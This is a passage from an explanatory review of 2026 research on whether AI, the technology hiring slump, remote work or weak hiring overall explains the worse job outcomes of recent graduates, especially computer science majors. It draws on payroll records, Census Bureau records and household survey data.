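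Tucker also tested the interest-rate explanation. Industries with high AI exposure were not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy, contrary to what Iscenko and Curto Millet suggest. Such changes may still explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment. If that fall was 12 percent, interest rates account for at most 3 points, leaving 9 or more for AI and everything else. The estimate may be too low if employers also reacted to rate rises they had expected. It also excludes the correction after over-hiring and the change in the tax treatment of software development.

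No explanation fits the timing well. When ChatGPT appeared, hiring of young workers fell abruptly relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries. A gradual correction should not produce such a sudden drop, but few companies could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot within a few months. In some of Tucker's estimates, trends had already begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

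*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, puts more emphasis on low hiring across the economy. It points out that the information sector employs only 2.3 percent of young college graduates, which is a good reason not to blame AI for the difficulties of graduates as a whole. The figure is less relevant to computer science graduates, who depend much more on technology employers, and it does not explain why young workers did worse in industries exposed to AI than elsewhere.

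### Graduates compared by major

Unlike these two studies, *Graduating into Disruption*, the September 2026 Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren, identifies workers' fields of study. That makes it the closest test of the claim about computer science.

*A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) describes a study that linked college records of bachelor's degrees to records of employment and earnings, which allowed the researchers to follow graduates into any industry. The study therefore includes computer science graduates working in coffee shops, whom a study of programmers would leave out.

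They then sorted the majors into ten groups by AI exposure, based on the jobs past graduates had taken. They kept these groups fixed, so graduates who switched to safer jobs after ChatGPT's release could not make their major look less exposed. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) lists computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education among the least.

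Finally, the researchers compared successive graduating classes across groups of majors with different exposure to AI. In the most exposed tenth of majors, the likelihood that a graduate had any recorded job in the quarter after graduating fell by 5 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Initial earnings for those who worked a full quarter fell by 13 percent. Employment fell less in the other exposed groups.

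About half of the earnings loss came from lower pay within the industries that employ these graduates, and the rest came from moves into lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail. As a hypothetical example, suppose 90 of 100 graduates take software jobs paying $20,000 a quarter and the other 10 take shop jobs paying $8,000, for an average of $18,800. In a later class, only 80 get software jobs, which now pay $18,500, and 20 take shop jobs, which still pay $8,000. The average falls 13 percent to $16,400. Half of that fall comes from lower software pay and half from the 10 additional graduates taking shop jobs.

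The losses shrink as graduates gain experience. Classes that entered the job market after ChatGPT's release also changed jobs more often, which suggests that some took stopgap jobs and later found better ones. Graduates of the majors most exposed to AI had not fully caught up by the end of the data, and it is too early to know whether they will.

These results are averages for the most exposed tenth of majors, so computer science graduates may have done better or worse. McClure (2026), in *Graduation Disruption*, plotted the paper's data by major and found that computing majors lost ground between 2022 and 2024.

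More important for the AI explanation, McClure's charts show that employment fell in every major whose AI exposure was more than one standard deviation above the average. Raderman had found no such pattern in the New York Fed's unemployment rates for 2023. The Census Bureau paper has much larger samples and another year of data, so its results deserve more weight. Employment also fell in some less exposed majors, such as intercultural and international studies, so AI cannot be the only cause.

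The slump in technology hiring remains the biggest problem for the AI interpretation. Gioino notes that a 13 percent loss of earnings is about what economists would expect from a severe recession, although the economy was not in one. But the software industry was in something very like a recession, with job openings down about two-thirds from their peak by August 2023. Computing graduates could well have lost this much in earnings without AI.

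Hill also notes that earnings in the most exposed majors had begun to weaken before ChatGPT's release. Comparing later graduates with those of 2022 may make the damage look worse, because the 2022 graduates entered the market when software openings were still well above normal. Hill concludes that AI is increasingly likely to be adding to graduates' difficulties, but that the study cannot show how much of the damage AI caused.

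Accounting and journalism graduates depend less on software companies than computing graduates do, so comparing the groups can help separate the effect of AI from that of the technology slump. If employment fell as much for them as for computing graduates with similar exposure to AI, that would favour AI as the explanation. A much larger fall in computing would be better explained by the slump. An average for the whole group cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

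### Why the unemployment rate can miss the damage

Employment records do not show who is looking for work, so they cannot be used to calculate an unemployment rate. In the example above, all 100 graduates in each class have jobs, so the unemployment rate is zero for both, even though 10 more graduates in the later class work in shops. This harm would appear in the underemployment rate or in pay.

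The records can also make the job market look worse than the unemployment rate does. Graduates who start a master's degree, work for themselves or move abroad may have no recorded job, but the New York Fed's table does not count them as unemployed. Some of the 5-point fall in initial employment could reflect these choices, although a shortage of good jobs may have prompted them.

The New York Fed's figures for 2024 cover about six graduating classes, only about two of which had entered the job market since ChatGPT's release. If employment in each of those two classes was 5 points lower, unemployment for the whole group would be only about 1.7 points higher (2/6 × 5), even if everyone affected kept looking for work. The increase would be smaller if the first of those classes had already begun to recover.

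The same calculation for 2023, when only one such class had graduated, gives about 0.8 points, but unemployment among recent computing graduates rose by about 2 points that year. Unless new computing graduates fared much worse than others in the most exposed tenth, more than half of the increase came from people who had graduated before ChatGPT existed. The technology slump is the more likely explanation for their difficulties.

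New graduates are a small share of the total, which may also explain why EIG found hardly any fall in the proportion of young computing graduates working in computing jobs. Most of the people in its figures had started their careers before the job market worsened. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that graduate unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026. For similar reasons, that finding is compatible with the damage in these records.

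## What monthly household surveys show

Unlike payroll and college records, the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS) shows who is looking for work. It also covers older graduates and young people without degrees, so researchers can check whether a problem is specific to new graduates.

### What the survey can and cannot detect

CPS interviewers survey each household for four months in a row, skip the next eight, and then survey it for another four. Researchers can therefore follow people as they move between employment, unemployment and being outside the labour force (neither working nor looking for work). The sample of around 100,000 people is large for the country as a whole but small once researchers divide it by age, education and occupation.

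The survey gives an incomplete picture of computer science graduates because it does not record college major and it classifies unemployed people by their last occupation, whatever job they now want. A January 2026 Dallas Fed article by Atkinson and Yamco, *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, gives the example of a computer science graduate whom AI prevents from ever becoming a programmer. If her last job was in a café, she appears in the data as an unemployed café worker.

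*What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Similar increases across the two groups are a common argument against AI displacement, and they are good evidence that experienced workers in exposed occupations have not lost their jobs in large numbers. They are much weaker evidence about graduates who never got a job in those occupations, some of whom may be raising the rate in the least exposed group.

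Atkinson and Yamco looked at employment rather than unemployment. They divided occupations into three groups by AI exposure and found that the share of workers aged 20 to 24 with jobs in the most exposed group fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Employment in the other groups held steady or rose.

Among young people entering the labour force, as students do when they graduate, the chance of finding a job highly exposed to AI in their first month fell by more than 3 percentage points after November 2023. Their chance of finding a job with low exposure held steady. Atkinson and Yamco found no similar pattern in earlier business cycles. The drop matches the payroll and Census Bureau findings that employers hired fewer beginners. Young people already in exposed jobs had not become more likely to lose them and become unemployed. Unemployed people were finding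 work more slowly, but this was true at every level of exposure.

The effect on the whole economy is small. Workers aged 20 to 24 are about 9 percent of the labour force, so even if everyone missing from the exposed jobs had become unemployed, national unemployment would be only 0.1 percentage points higher (0.9 percent of 9 percent). But the national rate is a poor test of what happened to computing graduates, because it would have risen by less than 0.02 points even if the number of unemployed computing graduates had doubled from 25,000 to 50,000.

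The most common jobs in the highly exposed group are retail supervisor, secretary and customer service representative, so these results are not mainly about programmers either. Atkinson and Yamco also warn that the cause could be something else related to exposure, such as education.

### Employment in programming jobs

Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, study jobs closer to those that computer science graduates want. The two Federal Reserve Board economists defined "coders" using official ratings of how important programming is in each occupation. The group includes software developers, web developers and database administrators, and makes up about 3.7 percent of US employment.

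Coder employment grew about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1 percent a year afterwards. In industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the workforce, growth fell from about 6 percent a year to roughly zero.

The technology hiring cuts are the obvious alternative explanation, so Crane and Soto estimated how coder employment would have changed if it had followed total employment in the industries that employ coders. Suppose an industry has 400 coders and 600 other workers, and the number of other workers falls by 10 percent, to 540. If the industry's decline affected everyone equally, the number of coders would also fall by 10 percent, to 360. If only 340 coders remain, the industry's decline accounts for 40 of the lost coding jobs, and something specific to coders accounts for the other 20.

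Measured against this benchmark, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before it. The occupations least exposed to AI had no consistent slowdown of this kind. Over three years, that difference is about 500,000 coder jobs, although Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated that many. Many of the people who would have filled them will have found other work, and AI may have created jobs elsewhere.

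Like Dodini and Smith's comparison of jobs within industries, the benchmark does not remove causes specific to developers, such as the 2022 tax change and over-hiring during the boom. The slowdown also appears in industries with few coders, where the tax change probably mattered less. But coders had already been falling behind their colleagues by about 1 point a year before ChatGPT, and a statistical test dates one break in the trend to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the end of the pandemic distorted the test's result. About half of their estimates lose statistical significance when they make the definition of a coder a quarter narrower or broader.

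The later timing fits AI better. The gap between coder employment and the benchmark widened significantly only in mid-2024, when coding tools had improved and interest rates were no longer rising. According to SIEPR, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their payroll study, the decline among entry-level workers also became notable only in 2024. AI may therefore have contributed more to computer science graduates' unemployment in 2024 than in 2023.

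This study offers the most direct explanation in CPS-based research of why computing majors did badly. There were about 5.7 million coder jobs when ChatGPT appeared. The economy would have added about 280,000 a year at the old growth rate, but fewer than 60,000 at the new one. The 362,000 recent computer science and computer engineering graduates span six years of age, so about 60,000 enter the job market each year. Employers also need to replace coders who retire, but new graduates compete for those openings with experienced workers and people from other majors. The study covers coders of all ages, so it cannot show how much of the slowdown fell on beginners.

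### Unemployment in the summer of 2026

If AI had been damaging graduates' prospects more each year as it improved, the class of 2026 should have had an especially hard time finding jobs. Fairlie and Wu tested this with CPS data for June, July and August, when most new graduates start looking for work. They compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because unemployment among young graduates is usually nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

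TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports on unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and who were no longer studying. Their unemployment rate was 6.3 percent in 2022, 7.8 percent in 2024 and 7.3 percent in summer 2026. It did not rise significantly relative to the rates for graduates aged 30 to 49 or young people without degrees.

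The unemployment rate could miss discouraged graduates who had stopped searching, so Fairlie and Wu also calculated a broader rate that included "sidelined" people, who said they wanted a job but were not actively looking. The broader rate was nearly 2 percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

The study compares 2026 with the previous four summers, of which only 2022 came before ChatGPT, and the labour market was unusually strong then. If AI had already raised unemployment by 2024, this comparison would miss that part of the effect. The study is therefore better at ruling out a sudden jump in 2026 than at measuring AI's full effect since 2022. Still, unemployment was lower in 2026 than in 2024, even though AI had become far more capable, which is hard to reconcile with large and growing damage to graduates in general.

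The overall unemployment rate for recent graduates is compatible with serious damage to computing graduates, because they are a small share of the total. The CPS cannot measure that share, but the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) finds that 10.3 percent of graduates aged 22 to 27 work in high-tech industries, which is a generous upper estimate of it. The true share is probably nearer 5 percent. If the 362,000 computing graduates were 10.3 percent of recent graduates, there would be only 3.5 million recent graduates, which is too few because US colleges award about two million bachelor's degrees a year.

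A 3-point rise in unemployment among computing graduates, with no change among other graduates, would raise the rate for all graduates by 0.31 points (0.103 × 3) if computing graduates are 10.3 percent of the total, and by 0.15 points if they are 5 percent.

Whether the CPS could detect this depends partly on its sample size. If one summer's sample includes 2,500 graduates aged 22 to 25 who are working or looking for work, and their unemployment rate is 7.3 percent, the standard error is √(0.073 × 0.927 / 2,500), or about 0.5 points. The 95 percent margin of error for a change between two summers is then about 1.4 points, more than four times the larger of the two effects. With 10,000 graduates in each summer's sample, the margin would still be 0.7 points.

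On these assumptions, unemployment among computing graduates would have to rise by about 14 points, to more than 20 percent, before the change in the overall rate exceeded the margin of error. If computing graduates made up 5 percent of all graduates, their unemployment rate would have to rise by nearly 30 points. The survey is much better at testing claims about graduates in general. If AI had raised unemployment by 3 points among half of all graduates, the overall rate would have risen by 1.5 points, which is just large enough to detect.

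### Remote work

Other economists have used the CPS to argue that remote work is the main reason unemployment has risen among young graduates. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel et al., 2026), a New York Fed article, estimates that remote work explains 64 percent of the increase. Employers may avoid hiring beginners into remote teams because it is harder to train people from a distance.

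Emanuel and her co-authors divided occupations into those that people can easily do remotely, such as software engineering, and those they cannot, such as mechanical engineering. In each group, they compared unemployment among graduates under 29 and older graduates. Between 2017–19 and 2022–24, young graduates' unemployment rose by almost 1 percentage point in the remote-friendly occupations, while older graduates' unemployment fell slightly. In the other occupations, the gap between young and old widened in 2020 but soon returned to normal. The 64 percent estimate combines the rise in young graduates' unemployment in remote-friendly occupations with the large share of young graduates who work in them.

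Records from one Fortune 500 company support the proposed mechanism. Its employees received more feedback when they sat near their colleagues, and young workers lost the most when they were apart. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed during the pandemic. After they reopened, it went back to hiring beginners, except on teams spread across several locations. All its teams faced the same economy and had access to the same AI tools, so this exception is good evidence that distance itself discouraged hiring beginners.

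One reader of the article pointed out that this evidence comes from software engineers at an online retailer, so it may not apply to finance or consulting. But the focus on software engineers makes it more useful for explaining computing graduates' troubles. Another reader suggested that experienced workers might be taking the remote jobs because they like them. Someone replied that people rarely change occupation and that the share of the labour force in remote-friendly occupations has barely changed. However, experienced programmers could still be competing for junior programming jobs, since they would not have to change occupation to do so.

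A bigger difficulty is that many remote-friendly jobs are also exposed to AI and concentrated in industries that over-hired. Emanuel reports that the pattern persists after holding AI exposure constant, but that control does not account for the hiring cuts in technology. The survey's use of last occupation is also a problem here, because it may count a new graduate looking for a software job as a former shop assistant. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work only slightly reduced the gap between young workers in the jobs most and least exposed to AI.

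The effect also looks too small to explain what happened in computing. Unemployment among all young graduates rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, so 64 percent of the increase is about 0.4 points. The increase in remote-friendly occupations was larger, at almost 1 point, but that is still about half of the 2-point rise among recent computing graduates in 2023 alone.

The Harvard economist David Deming favours remote work as the explanation because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, OPB reports. But higher interest rates fit that date better than remote work, which had become widespread two years earlier. Remote work is a better match for the slower deterioration among graduates as a whole. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that their unemployment rate was already above that of other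 working-age people in early 2021 and that the gap then widened. But graduates also had the higher rate just before the pandemic, so remote work cannot fully explain the gap either.

Remote work may have mattered more once hiring slowed. During the boom, software companies needed people badly enough to train beginners remotely, but they no longer had to once they had plenty of experienced applicants. Fairlie and Wu also find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work is available.

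### Low hiring across the economy

EPI argues that graduates are struggling mainly because employers everywhere are hiring less. It combines a monthly survey of employers, which measures hiring, with CPS data on where graduates work. Employers' monthly hires fell from an average of 4.4 percent of their workforce in the year to April 2022 to 3.3 percent in the year to March 2026. The later rate is about the same as in 2013, when the labour market was still recovering from the Great Recession.

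Between 2023 and 2026, hiring fell most in leisure and hospitality, where AI can do relatively little of the work. The industries that employ many young graduates had smaller declines in hiring than average. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, so total employment could stay steady while new graduates found it harder to get hired.

EPI also compared young graduates with people of the same age who had no four-year degree. On a scale where the average occupation scores zero, EPI scores young graduates' jobs at 1.00 for AI exposure and young non-graduates' jobs at −0.61. Yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years, and their employment rates followed similar trends. If AI were the main cause, graduates should have done worse than non-graduates.

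This is a strong argument about young people in general, although similar increases can have different causes. The non-graduates' unemployment rate is also an imperfect guide to what would have happened to graduates without AI because, as Waldron described, non-graduates' labour force participation has fallen over the long term.

Low hiring across the economy does not by itself explain why computing graduates did worse than other graduates. The slowdown would also have to have hit computing harder, and the explanation for that would again be the technology hiring cuts, AI or both.

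EPI finds little sign of a collapse in technology, where employment has fallen by only 0.7 percent since 2023. But employment can remain stable with very little hiring if few people leave. EPI's occupational figures are also too broad to show what happened to programmers, because they group programmers with nurses and teachers in a "professional" category, where employment has grown by 3.1 percent since 2023.
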